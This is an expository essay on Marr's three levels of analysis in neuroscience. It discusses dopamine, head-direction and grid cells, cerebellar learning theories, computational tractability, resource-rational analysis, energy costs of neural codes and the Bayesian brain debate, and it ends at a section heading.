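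Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, describes a tight link between theory and experiment throughout this research. A later example came from artificial intelligence, where programs had begun to learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. Suppose a cue leads to 0 or 10 drops of juice with equal probability. A cell that gives positive errors three times the weight of negative ones will settle at the value where

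3 · (10 − V) = V

which is V = 7.5. A cell with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. Five drops should therefore disappoint the first cell and please the second. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported this kind of diversity in recordings from mice.

Willshaw, Dayan and Morris (2015), in *Memory, modelling and Marr*, use the case to illustrate the three levels. The task is to control behaviour optimally. One algorithm learns the worth of current actions from temporal-difference errors, which the bursts of dopamine neurons carry. Another learns a model of the world and plans by searching through it. (Dayan helped to build the dopamine theory, so this isn't a neutral choice of example.)

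The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that some researchers would discard the prediction-error account of dopamine because of what it fails to explain, while others would revise it because its rivals can't explain the older findings. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) describes experiments by Qian, Burrell and colleagues that favour revision. The researchers changed how reliably a cue predicted reward, and dopamine responses followed the errors one would calculate from the animal's own beliefs about what was happening and when. If that is right, a theorist who knows the task the experimenter designed, but not the task the animal believes it is doing, will compute the wrong errors.

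### A ring that keeps track of heading

Some neurons in a rat's brain fire only when its head points in one particular direction, whatever its location. Jeffrey Taube, Robert Muller and James Ranck described these head-direction cells in 1990. The animal has to keep the signal up to date in the dark, when it can only add up its own turns:

heading now = starting heading + sum of all turns since

In 1995 William Skaggs and colleagues proposed a circuit for this, and Kechen Zhang gave a mathematical treatment the next year. Imagine the cells in a circle, ordered by preferred direction. Cells with similar preferences excite each other and the rest inhibit each other, for instance with a connection between cells i and j of strength

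w = J₁ · cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) − J₀

where θᵢ and θⱼ are their preferred directions and J₁ and J₀ are constants. With suitable values, the ring supports one patch of activity, which can rest anywhere and stays put without input. Theorists call this a ring attractor. To move the patch, the network needs connections that are shifted slightly to one side and become active when the animal turns that way.

The model's cells were drawn in a circle only for convenience and need not form one in the brain, but in the fruit fly they nearly do. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman imaged a doughnut-shaped structure in the brains of flies walking on a ball in a virtual scene. A single patch of activity travelled around the doughnut as the fly turned, and it persisted in darkness. Two years later Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to create a second patch elsewhere on the doughnut, and the original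 patch died out, as mutual inhibition predicts. Other groups found two sets of neurons with connections offset in opposite directions, one for each direction of turning.

This is an impressive success for theory, because the prediction came from work on rats and was confirmed in an insect. But Skaggs and Zhang were explaining cells that physiologists had already recorded. Without those recordings, a theorist who knew only that animals keep track of their heading could have proposed many other codes, such as a single neuron whose firing rate rises with the heading angle.

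### Grid cells and replay

Tracking position is the same kind of problem as tracking heading, except that the animal can add up its movements instead of its turns. But no theory of position tracking led anyone to look for grid cells, which Pillow gives as an example of a discovery that came from data. In 2005 Torkel Hafting, working with May-Britt and Edvard Moser, reported that cells in the rat's entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, each fire at many places in a room, and that these places form a regular triangular grid.

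Theorists later found good reasons for a brain to have grid cells. Cells with lattices of different spacings can together specify a position very precisely, much as the hands of a clock do for time. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained an artificial network to track its own position, and grid-like units appeared in it. In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete found that many such networks learned to track position without developing grids, which weakened the case for counting the 2018 result as a success for starting from the task. The lattices depended on particular choices about how the network had to report its position, and the researchers who made those choices knew what they hoped to find.

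Pillow's other example, hippocampal replay, is weaker. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that hippocampal cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept afterward. Marr had published a theory in 1971 that involved something similar. As Willshaw and colleagues explain, he took the hippocampus to be a temporary store for the day's events, which it would pass overnight to the neocortex to be sorted into categories. A day's memories come to about 100,000 at no more than one event a second, and Marr calculated the size and connections a network would need to hold them.

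Marr proposed that the hippocampus would present stored events again during sleep, two decades before anyone recorded it, though he didn't predict which cells would reactivate or in what order. Researchers have since given up the idea that memories are simply transferred from the hippocampus to the cortex. They now think that both record an event from the start, and that the exchange between them stabilises the cortical memory, usually over much longer than a night.

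Another prediction of the same theory, that the brain can recover a whole memory from a fragment with the help of connections that output cells make onto one another, also held up. Researchers now identify those cells as the ones in CA3, a part of the hippocampus. In 2002 Kazu Nakazawa and colleagues bred mice whose CA3 cells lacked a receptor they need to change their synapses. The mice could find a hidden platform in a pool of water when all the usual landmarks were visible, but had trouble when most were missing.

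But Marr also assumed that the hippocampus inherits random patterns from the cortex. In the same year, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when a rat is in one particular spot. Marr's theory of memory had given no reason to expect place cells, head-direction cells or grid cells, which have since made space central to the study of the hippocampus.

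### The cerebellum, from the wiring up

Before Marr argued for starting with the task, he had started from anatomy. The cerebellum helps to control movement, and its wiring is exceptionally regular. John Eccles, Masao Ito and János Szentágothai described that wiring in a 1967 book. In *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex* (1969), Marr observed that the structure was well understood but had no plausible interpretation, and he set out to supply one. The idea that the cerebellum learns motor skills came from Giles Brindley, his doctoral supervisor, so even here Marr didn't infer the task from the wiring alone.

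Purkinje cells, the output cells of the cerebellar cortex, receive two kinds of input. Each cell gets a single climbing fibre, which winds all over it and excites it strongly. It also gets about 200,000 weak contacts from parallel fibres, the axons of granule cells, which receive their input from mossy fibres. Marr proposed that the mossy fibres carry information about the context of a movement and that the climbing fibre carries the instruction to move. During practice, the Purkinje cell learns which contexts go with the instruction. Later, the context alone is enough to trigger the movement.

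For this to work, similar contexts mustn't be confused. Marr gave that job to the granule cells, each of which fires only when a particular small combination of mossy fibres is active. He called such a combination a codon. If two contexts each activate L mossy fibres and have W of them in common, and a codon contains R fibres, then the fraction of codons they share is roughly

(W / L)ᴿ

Two contexts that share 80 percent of their active mossy fibres share only about 41 percent of their codons when R = 4, and 33 percent when R = 5.

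Marr's central prediction was that a parallel fibre's synapse on the Purkinje cell grows stronger when the parallel fibre and the climbing fibre are active together. His theory would fail if this were false. He also predicted that no other synapses in the cerebellum change, but the theory depended less on this.

In *A Theory of Cerebellar Function* (1971), James Albus, an engineer at NASA, independently reached a theory similar to Marr's. He compared the cerebellum to the perceptron, an early learning machine that adjusts its connections when it makes a mistake. He argued that learning would be stable only if the cerebellum stored patterns mainly by weakening synapses, whereas Marr's theory had them strengthen. Ito had proposed in 1970 that the climbing fibre signals an error, and in 1982 he and his colleagues showed experimentally that this weakening, called long-term depression, occurs.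 Others later found that the synapses strengthen when parallel fibres are active and the climbing fibre is silent.

Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues (2020), in *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum*, show why this sign makes sense. Let xᵢ be the activity of parallel fibre i and wᵢ the strength of its synapse, so that the Purkinje cell's output is y = Σ wᵢxᵢ. Purkinje cells inhibit the cells they contact, so the rest of the brain in effect receives −y. If the desired signal is ŷ, the error is ŷ − (−y) = ŷ + y, and the steepest way to reduce its square is to change each synapse by

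Δwᵢ = −2ε · (ŷ + y) · xᵢ

where ε is a small positive number. Suppose that the climbing fibre fires above its resting rate when the error is positive and below it when the error is negative. Then active synapses should weaken when the climbing fibre fires and strengthen when it is quiet, as the experiments found. With the opposite sign, each change would make the error larger.

Marr built the theory on anatomy and set aside a physiological fact he knew, that Purkinje cells are inhibitory. He assumed that the nervous system has some way of turning their output into a command to move.

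The shared core of the three theories has held up well. Silva, Ramírez-Buriticá and colleagues (2024), in *Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning*, tested it in mice, which learn to blink at a flash of light if a puff of air to the eye follows it. They replaced the puff with laser stimulation of climbing fibres. The laser caused little or no blinking, yet over several days the mice learned to blink at the light, and they timed the blink to when the laser was due. When the climbing fibres were silenced, mice that received real puffs did not learn. Even a slight reduction in the fibres' signals, a side effect of the genetic modification, prevented learning. Stimulating Purkinje cells directly could also produce the learned response, so climbing fibre stimulation isn't the only way to train it in the laboratory, but natural learning seems to depend on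 climbing fibres.

The rest of Marr's theory has held up less well. Many other synapses in the cerebellum turned out to change, although Kawato and colleagues estimate that parallel-fibre synapses outnumber all of those combined by about fifty to one. The codon idea is still disputed. It requires that only a few granule cells be active at once, but imaging studies have shown large proportions active together. Kawato and colleagues reply that a camera taking 30 frames a second can't settle this, because if half the cells are active within one frame, as few as 1.5 percent may be active in any given millisecond. *マーの小脳理論*, an entry in a Japanese encyclopaedia of brain science, however, judges codons and most of the theory's other elements refuted or without positive support.

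Marr also seems to have mistaken the task. He and Albus thought that the cerebellum recognises patterns, whereas Ito thought that it controls movements, producing a graded output that depends smoothly on its inputs. Kawato and colleagues side with Ito for most motor learning. The wiring was enough for Marr to identify the right synapse and teaching signal, but not the sign of the synaptic change or the exact task. Albus got the sign by asking what a learning procedure needs in order to be stable, which is a question about the algorithm. This favours working on several levels at once over starting at the top or the bottom and staying there.

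### What became of Marr's theory of vision

Marr's larger programme in *Vision* is the most direct test of his own advice. It treats seeing as a series of representations, each of which makes some facts explicit for the next stage to use:

- **Zero-crossings**, which the second stereo algorithm matched, probably mark a real edge if they coincide in filters of several sizes.
- **The primal sketch** combines these into a list of edges, bars, blobs and line ends, with their positions and orientations, and groups them into larger patterns.
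- **The 2½-D sketch**, where that algorithm stored its depths, combines them with motion, shading and other cues to give the distance and slant of each visible surface.
- **The 3-D model** describes an object's shape independently of the viewpoint, as an arrangement of simple solids such as cylinders. A person becomes something like a jointed stick figure with thick limbs.

Pillow's list of dead ends includes zero-crossings, blobs and the 2½-D sketch. The turning point for object recognition came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in an annual contest. They had trained it on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. With five guesses per picture, the network was wrong about 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the next-best entry. Training had adjusted its millions of connections to produce the right labels,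 without anyone programming it to find edges, surfaces or cylinders.

The harsh verdict on Marr's theory is deserved for recognition. He held that a system must recover an object's shape before it can name the object, but the networks got far better results without any explicit description of shape. The verdict is less fair to the 2½-D sketch. Engineers now train networks to estimate the distance and slant of the surface at each point in a photograph, which is the information Marr wanted in the sketch, although they have replaced his procedures for computing it. A theory that does worse in engineering may also still be right about people, though the recordings from V1 don't support zero-crossings either.

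Marr had earlier proposed that the retina uses Land and McCann's method to separate surface colour from lighting. Sejnowski reports that the proposal's predictions were not borne out, and that later recordings suggested the visual cortex does this instead. The theory of the task was reasonable, but nothing in it indicated that the retina was the wrong place to look.

### Easy problems and hard ones

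Pillow illustrates his pattern with an easy problem, sound localisation, and a hard one, object recognition. To test the pattern on other cases, we need a definition of "easy" that doesn't depend on whether the theory succeeded. One option is to call a problem easy if someone can write down the correct answer as a short formula or rule.

| Problem | Short rule for the answer? | Did the theory precede the key recordings? | Result |
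|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a sound by its timing | Yes | Yes | Confirmed in the owl, doubtful in small mammals |
| Separating surface colour from lighting | Yes, if lighting changes gradually | Yes | Predictions for the retina failed |
| Tracking heading | Yes | No | Confirmed in the fly |
| Tracking position | Yes | Yes, in outline | Missed grid cells |
| Matching the two eyes' images | Partly | Partly | Constraints lasted, algorithms doubtful |
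| Choosing actions for future reward | Only in simple settings | The algorithm did, but not its link to dopamine | Broadly confirmed, now under revision |
| Recognising objects | No | Yes | Overtaken by trained networks |

The pattern fits Pillow's own two cases but few of the cases between them. Tracking position is about as easy to state as tracking heading, yet theorists did not predict grid cells. The retina theory addressed an easy problem and was wrong. Computing the best possible action is hopelessly difficult in all but the simplest circumstances, as Willshaw and colleagues point out, yet the theory of that problem has guided experiments on reward for thirty years. Pillow could reply that most of those experiments used a single cue and a drop of juice, which is an easy version of the problem.

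Both sides also choose their cases by outcome. A list of discoveries that no theory anticipated excludes theory's successes by definition, and it leaves out the recordings that led nowhere, such as those behind the stalled search for feature detectors that had discouraged Marr. Admirers of theory cite Jeffress but overlook the many models that no experiment ever supported. The table has the same weakness because it lists famous cases. Nobody has counted all the attempts of either kind, so their success rates are unknown.

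Object recognition is also poor evidence for Pillow's alternative, which is to look carefully at neural data first. Physiology did contribute to the network built by Krizhevsky and colleagues, whose general design descends from a model that Kunihiko Fukushima published in 1980, with layers inspired by Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells. But the improvement in 2012 came from data, computing power and training, not from neural recordings. The case shows that people couldn't write down a good theory of recognition by hand, but not that they would have found one by studying neurons.

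There is a better argument for paying early attention to hardware. In many artificial networks one can mix the activities of the units in a layer and undo the mixture in the next layer's connections. If x is the list of activities, W the connections and R a rotation, then

(W R⁻¹)(R x) = W x

The rotation changes every unit's response but leaves the output unchanged, so a single unit's response reveals little about the algorithm. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that biological details break such symmetries. For example, a real neuron can't fire at a negative rate, and most rotations would require some neurons to do so. These details make the responses of single neurons characteristic of particular algorithms, so researchers can infer the algorithm from the responses. This supports Pillow's suggestion that studying the hardware can be the easier way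 to find an algorithm, although it doesn't reveal what the algorithm is for.

Among these cases, only Jeffress's delay lines clearly support the priority claim as a rule about what to do first, and even Jeffress could rely on earlier experiments showing that people use the difference in timing between the ears. With dopamine and heading, physiologists made a discovery, theorists explained it in terms of the task, and the explanation led to the next round of experiments. These cases fit Edelman's version of the advice better than Marr's, because a research group can adopt a hypothesis about the task at the start of its own project even when someone else's recordings suggested it.

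Marr's distinction between Type 1 problems, which have a short theory, and Type 2 problems, which don't, is also close to what Pillow means by "easy" and "hard". But Marr expected fluent abilities to be Type 1, and recognising a cup, which people do as fluently as anything, seems to be Type 2.

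## How hardware and limited resources constrain the computation

Starting with the task makes sense only if a researcher can study it separately from the hardware. If neurons limit what a brain can compute, someone who ignores them may analyse a task the brain doesn't perform. Marr and Poggio called the levels "nearly independent" in 1976, and in *Vision* Marr described them as "coupled, but only loosely". In the dialogue that ends the book, an imaginary critic asks whether the levels are independent, and Marr answers "Not really", because the hardware affects the algorithm. But he adds that the task alone determines the computational theory.

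The critic then supposes that neurons can't easily carry out the better of two theories of some process. Marr agreed that this could happen and thought it already had, in the perception of shape from shading. Berthold Horn had worked out equations for recovering a surface's shape from the way its brightness varies. A computer could solve them in simple cases, but Marr suspected that they were unreasonably hard for a network of neurons. People judge shape from shading poorly, perhaps because they rely on simple assumptions that are often false. Marr still valued Horn's theory as background for discovering the "poor man's version" that people use. This is a large concession, because it means that the limits of people's hardware may lead them to compute a different function from the one the task calls for.

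### What neurons rule out

The best-known objection to the independence of the levels comes from Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski (1988) in *What Is Computational Neuroscience?* They accept that a known algorithm can run on many machines, since an algorithm doesn't specify any physical parts. But they deny that this helps anyone discover which algorithm a brain uses. Multiple realisability even makes this harder, because the more algorithms can compute a function, the less we can infer from the function about which one the brain uses.

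Churchland and colleagues argue that the space of possible computations is so vast that a theorist who ignores the brain will almost certainly search the wrong part of it. Evolution can't start from scratch as an engineer can, so it adapts what already exists. An engineer might design an excellent device for stereo vision that would not fit the rest of an animal's nervous system.

Speed is also a constraint. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that neurons need a few milliseconds for each step, while people do many complicated things in about half a second. That leaves time for only about a hundred steps in a row, although a brain can do a great deal in parallel at each step. This rules out any algorithm that needs a million sequential steps. Marr had used similar reasoning when he came to think that the cooperative stereo algorithm needed too many updates.

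All this shows that neurons narrow the choice of algorithms, as Marr accepted. Churchland and colleagues also claim that the analysis of the task depends on neurobiology, but they give less support for this. Their best argument is that an animal fleeing a predator is better off with a rough answer now than a perfect one in several minutes. If so, a theory of how to compute exact depth may describe the wrong task. But the predator is part of the animal's environment, so a computational theory could include the deadline without mentioning neurons.

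Brain data can help researchers choose between existing theories. Love (2020), in *Levels of biological plausibility*, gives an example from research on how people learn categories. A prototype model compares new items with a stored average of the category's members, while an exemplar model compares them with stored individual members. Both models fitted people's choices in one experiment equally well, but changes in brain activity followed the internal states of the exemplar model more closely. Love, who took part in that work, adds that nobody could have got the idea of a prototype or an exemplar from the brain scans alone.

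### Theories that would take too long to compute

Some limits apply to any hardware. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), Iris van Rooij argued that a computational theory can't be true of people if no algorithm could produce its answers in a realistic time. A theory might define the right answer precisely and explain why it is right, but still describe something no brain could do.

In 1998, Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt gave a precise form to the theory that people adopt the most coherent set of beliefs. In their version, links connect pairs of beliefs that support each other or conflict. A person satisfies a link between supporting beliefs by accepting both or rejecting both, and a link between conflicting beliefs by accepting only one. Each link has a weight, and the most coherent set satisfies links with the greatest total weight.

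Suppose a detective knows that a thief forced a lock. This evidence supports the butler's guilt with a weight of 2 and the gardener's with a weight of 1, and the conflict between the two accusations has a weight of 3. Accusing only the butler scores 2 + 3 = 5, only the gardener 1 + 3 = 4, both 2 + 1 = 3, and neither 0. Accusing only the butler is therefore the most coherent choice.

Two beliefs, each either true or false, give four combinations to check, and n beliefs give 2ⁿ. At a billion combinations a second, checking them all would take about 37 years for 60 beliefs and about 40 trillion years for 100.

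A problem can involve a huge number of combinations and still be easy to solve. Sixty names have far more than 2⁶⁰ possible orders, yet a computer can sort them with a few hundred comparisons. To show that a theory is intractable, one must therefore show that no fast method exists for the problem it poses. Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the problems that can be solved fast, and the class NP contains those whose solutions can be checked fast. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the most coherent set of beliefs is NP-hard. If P is not equal to NP, which nobody had proved by December 2026, then no fast method exists for finding that set.

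More precise estimates of how long such problems take often relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n, where 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each with up to three alternatives. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a proof checked by the computer program Lean, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the same month. It is still true that certain problems would take exponential time if the hypothesis held, but this is no longer a reason to think that they take exponential time.

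This matters for theories of the mind because a method can be slower than any fixed power of n and still be fast enough for problems of ordinary size. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps would need only 1,024 steps for 100 beliefs. Even if nobody has found such a method for the coherence problem, NP-hardness alone doesn't make a problem of moderate size impractical to solve.

Van Rooij's remedy was to revise the theory so that it covers only the cases people can manage. Suppose only k pairs of beliefs conflict. At most 2k beliefs belong to those pairs, so there are at most 2²ᵏ = 4ᵏ ways to accept or reject them. The remaining beliefs have only supporting links, so for each of these combinations a standard fast algorithm can find the best choice for the rest. Someone with 100 beliefs and five conflicts would have to run that algorithm at most 1,024 times. The revised theory makes the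 new prediction that people will reason well when few of their beliefs conflict and badly when many do.

Marr could have accepted this kind of constraint without giving up his claim that computational theory must come first. The number of steps a problem requires is a mathematical fact about the problem, so a theorist can investigate it before anyone records from a neuron. The hardware only sets a rough limit on the number of steps.

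### Including the cost of thinking

A common reply to van Rooij is that the brain finds approximate answers. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij (2011) showed, in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure*, that good approximations can also be intractable. But a person may do well enough with a poor approximation if a better one costs too much. Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman developed this idea in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2015), under the name of resource-rational analysis. In simplified form, their proposal is that the mind should use the procedure

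m* = argmax { E[u(m)] − E[cost(m)] }, taken over all m in M

Here M is the set of procedures that the mind's hardware can run, u(m) is the value of the result of procedure m, and cost(m) is the value lost to the time and effort m takes. E is the average over the situations the person may meet, and argmax gives the procedure with the greatest difference.

As an example, take a shopper choosing between two queues. The left one has been faster on 70 percent of past visits, but the shopper can't consult this figure directly and can only recall visits one at a time, at random. The shopper recalls an odd number of visits and joins the queue that was faster on most of them. If P is the chance of choosing left, the chance of joining the faster queue is

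0.7 · P + 0.3 · (1 − P)

Recalling one visit gives P = 0.7 and a success rate of 58 percent. Three visits give P = 0.784 and a success rate of about 61 percent. Let joining the faster queue be worth 1:

| Visits recalled | Chance of success | Net value if each recall costs 0.01 | Net value if each recall costs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.570 | **0.560** |
| 3 | 0.614 | 0.584 | 0.554 |
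| 5 | 0.635 | **0.585** | 0.535 |
| 7 | 0.650 | 0.580 | 0.510 |

If the shopper could recall any number of visits without penalty, she would always choose the left-hand queue and succeed 70 percent of the time. When each recall reduces the payoff by 0.02, the best policy is to recall a single visit, which means choosing the right-hand queue 30 percent of the time. People often match their choices to the odds in this way, which looks like a mistake if one ignores the effort of thinking. Edward Vul and colleagues made a similar argument for deciding from very few samples in *One and Done?* (2014).

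In this analysis, the hardware affects what the system ought to compute, since the resources a recall uses depend on how memory works. Love objects that the result is no longer an account at two connected levels. He argues that a procedure that only approximates the function in the computational theory doesn't compute that function, just as a program that leaves some numbers out of order isn't a sorting program. Another computational theory may match the procedure's output better. In Love's view, adding the resource demands to the computational theory doesn't help, because they are assumptions about processing.

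Love is right that resource-rational analysis doesn't fit neatly into Marr's scheme, but this could equally be a reason to change the scheme. Some researchers have proposed further levels. A more practical problem is that a theorist who can choose both the costs and the set M can make almost any behaviour look optimal. The queue model is testable only if someone measures or manipulates the cost independently, for example by putting the shopper under time pressure. There is also a risk of regress, because working out the best way to think may take longer than thinking. Evolution or learning would have to do most of that work in advance.

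### Two neurons and two variables

Neurons also have limits that other machines lack. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, which James Whittington and William Dorrell published in January 2026, emphasizes two: firing rates can't be negative, and firing uses energy. Because of these limits, some mixtures of the units' activities can use more energy than others even when the network's output is the same.

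Let e₁ and e₂ be independent variables, each equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and let two neurons represent them. If each neuron represents one variable, it needs a constant added to keep its firing rate from falling below zero:

r₁ = e₁ + 1 and r₂ = e₂ + 1

The average of e₁² is 1/3, so the mean squared activity of each neuron is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3, and the total is 8/3. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees, so that each neuron responds to both variables:

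r₁ = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 + √2 and r₂ = (e₁ − e₂)/√2 + √2

The added constant has to be larger, at √2, because (e₁ + e₂)/√2 can be as low as −√2. The variable part of each neuron's activity still has a mean square of 1/3, but the constant now contributes 2, so the total for the two neurons is 2 × (1/3 + 2) = 14/3. If squared activity is a fair measure of energy, the rotated code uses 75 percent more energy to carry the same information.

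Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. If a neuron weights the two variables by m₁ and m₂, the mixture adds 2·|m₁|·|m₂| to its mean squared activity. This term is zero only when at least one weight is zero, so the code with the lowest mean squared activity gives each neuron at most one variable.

A later correction narrows the theorem to codes in which each firing rate is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant. With four neurons, another kind of code uses less energy. Each quantity gets a pair of neurons, one that fires when it is positive and one that fires when it is negative, so no constant is needed. The correction describes a code of this type that mixes e₁ and e₂ and has a total of 2/3. The best code covered by the theorem with equally strong output connections has a total of 4/3. An unmixed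 code with paired neurons also has a total of 2/3, so in this case unmixed neurons save no energy over mixed ones. Simulations support the wider idea. Whittington and colleagues trained several kinds of artificial network, including nonlinear ones, and found that the neurons separated the variables when the networks had to keep activity non-negative and both activity and connection weights small. Without these constraints, the neurons mixed the variables.

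The best code also depends on which values occur together. Suppose e₁ and e₂ are never both extreme, so that |e₁| + |e₂| is at most 1. Unmixed neurons still need a constant of 1, but the rotated neurons need only 1/√2, so the rotated code uses less energy. Whittington and colleagues therefore expect the brain to separate some variables and mix others. If objects move between occasions, an animal's position in the room and its position relative to an object vary independently, and separate groups of neurons should represent them. If the objects never move, one position predicts the other, and mixed neurons make more sense. In rats, grid cells represent position in the room and object-vector cells represent position relative to objects.

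### Reading an algorithm from single neurons

If energy favours one algorithm over another, the responses of single neurons can show which one a network has learned. Whittington and Dorrell take an example from work by Devon Jarvis and colleagues. A small network must learn four answers, where Δ is a positive number:

| Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, Δ) | +1 |
| (1, −1, −Δ) | −1 |
| (−1, 1, −Δ) | −1 |
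| (−1, −1, Δ) | +1 |

The network could use only the third number, whose sign always gives the answer. This takes two neurons between input and output, one for each sign. It could instead use four neurons, each tuned to one of the inputs. Whittington and Dorrell calculate the smallest possible sum of squared connection weights for each method: 4/Δ for the two neurons and 8/√(2 + Δ²) for the four. The sums are equal when Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. At Δ = 1 the two-neuron method has the smaller sum, 4 against 4.6. At Δ = 0.5 its sum rises to 8, while the four-neuron method's is only 5.3, because reading a weak signal requires strong connections.

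Both networks give the same four answers, so we can't tell from the answers which algorithm a network uses. But a neuron that responds to both of the inputs whose correct answer is +1 belongs to the two-neuron method, and a neuron that responds to just one of the four inputs belongs to the other. A researcher who already knows the task and the two candidate methods could therefore identify the algorithm by recording from a single neuron.

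The resources that connections require can also affect what the network computes for new inputs. At Δ = 0.5, consider the input (1, 1, −0.5), which is not among the four. The two-neuron network outputs −1 because the third number is negative. The four-neuron network outputs about +0.56 because the input most resembles (1, 1, 0.5). When the task doesn't specify an output, the resources that connections require can decide it, so the implementational level helps determine the function at the computational level.

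Whittington and Dorrell distinguish biological details that constrain the choice of algorithm from those that support whatever algorithm is running, and they don't think most details are of the first kind. A computer needs the impurities that engineers add to its silicon, but these don't favour one program over another, whereas limited memory rules some programs out. In a brain, surplus ion channels help neurons work at different temperatures, so Whittington and Dorrell count them as supporting details. They guess that most facts about dendrites, glia and the exact timing of pulses also belong in this group.

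Whittington and Dorrell's evidence is that theories with very simple model neurons have explained the cerebellum, dopamine and the sense of heading. These are famous successes, so they don't show how often simple models fail. Timing matters in the barn owl's delay lines, for example, though Whittington and Dorrell allow for exceptions. They also call their thesis a long way from proven, especially in vision, where researchers often don't know the task. If they are right, a theorist can leave out most facts about the brain, but has to look at them first to learn which few to keep.

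### The dispute over the Bayesian brain

Some critics suspect that the separation of levels protects computational theories from evidence. Pillow objects to leaving neural data until late in the research, and the argument has been fiercest over the Bayesian brain, the idea that perception and thought follow Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

Here P(h) is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis h before the data d arrive, and P(h | d) is its probability afterwards. Many Bayesians present their models as computational-level accounts. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, quote Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Alan Yuille, who wrote in a 2006 article that "there is no commitment" about how the cognitive system actually tries to solve the problem.

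In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love complained that Bayesian models of cognition have too few constraints. These models largely ignore mechanisms, and Jones and Love think they also pay too little attention to the environment. In *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025), Mangalam goes further and calls the whole framework unfalsifiable. He says its defenders call it a metaphor when critics ask about mechanisms, then claim it describes real mechanisms when critics call the metaphor too loose. He also says modellers often adjust the prior to fit the results.

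A simple case shows why adjusting the prior is a problem. In a standard Bayesian model of perception, a person's estimate is a weighted average of the measurement and the mean of the prior:

estimate = w · measurement + (1 − w) · prior mean

The weight w is larger when the measurement is more reliable. Suppose someone sees a line 10 cm long and judges it to be 8 cm. The model fits this judgement with a prior mean of 0 cm and w = 0.8, but also with a prior mean of 5 cm and w = 0.6. If both numbers can be chosen to fit the data, one judgement can't count against the model. But suppose a researcher has already measured the lengths the person usually sees and the noise in the person's vision, and these measurements give a prior mean of 5 cm and w = 0.5. The model then predicts a judgement of 7.5 cm, and repeated judgements averaging 8 cm would be evidence against it.

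According to Bechtel and Shagrir, the Bayesians Chater and colleagues replied to Jones and Love in 2011 that Bayesian analyses often do make explicit assumptions about the structure of the environment. They also defended Marr's order of research with the example of a pocket calculator whose symbols we don't understand, arguing that we are much more likely to work out its algorithms once we realise that it does addition. Bechtel and Shagrir agree, but ask how anyone would discover that it does addition. Marr's answer was to look for clues in the environment, but they think he was too optimistic about how easy these are to find.

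Some of the inconsistency Mangalam complains about may come from differences between researchers. As he notes, some believe that circuits of neurons literally carry out Bayes' rule, while others claim only that people behave as if they were following it. A researcher who consistently holds either view isn't retreating from anything.

The charge of immunity is stronger against a practice in Bayesian modelling that Bechtel and Shagrir describe. Bayesian models often describe the function a system should compute, whereas Marr's theories described the function it does compute. The modeller assumes that the real system approximates the ideal function, and so can dismiss any mismatch as a flaw in the approximation. A theory can avoid this weakness without mentioning neurons. Marr and Poggio's theory of stereo vision, for example, makes claims about surfaces that are definite enough to have a known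 exception.

### How the brain holds the eyes still

Bechtel and Shagrir's defence of the three levels doesn't require them to be independent. In their view, the levels answer different questions about one mechanism, and an answer at any level can limit the possible answers at the others. Their example is a circuit in the brainstem that controls the eyes. Signals that direct an eye movement specify its velocity, but to hold the eye in its new place the muscles need a signal for position. The circuit gets one from the other by integration, which means adding up the velocity over time:

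position now = starting position + ∫ velocity dt

The eye's position is the integral of its velocity, so integration is the right function for the circuit to compute. Physiologists had recorded velocity signals going into the circuit and position signals coming out. Theorists needed both these recordings and the known relation between velocity and position to infer that the circuit integrates.

The hardware makes the integration difficult, because a neuron on its own loses most of its charge within about a tenth of a second, while the eyes may have to stay still for much longer. In a common model, the neurons solve this by exciting one another. If τ is the time over which a single neuron's activity fades, and feedback returns a fraction w of that activity, the circuit's activity fades over a time of

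τ / (1 − w)

With τ = 0.1 seconds and w = 0.995, this comes to 20 seconds. If w falls to 0.98, it drops to 5 seconds. A fact about single neurons therefore rules out an algorithm without feedback, but it doesn't change the reason for integrating. It also explains why the eyes slowly drift back towards the centre when a person looks to one side in complete darkness, which the computational theory does not predict.

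## Disputes over how many levels there are and where learning fits

Bechtel and Shagrir's defence assumes that each level corresponds to a definite question. Pillow calls the three levels arbitrary and incomplete, and finds attempts to sort neuroscience into them often unproductive. Even philosophers who accept the levels disagree about what belongs at the top level.

### Four readings of the computational level

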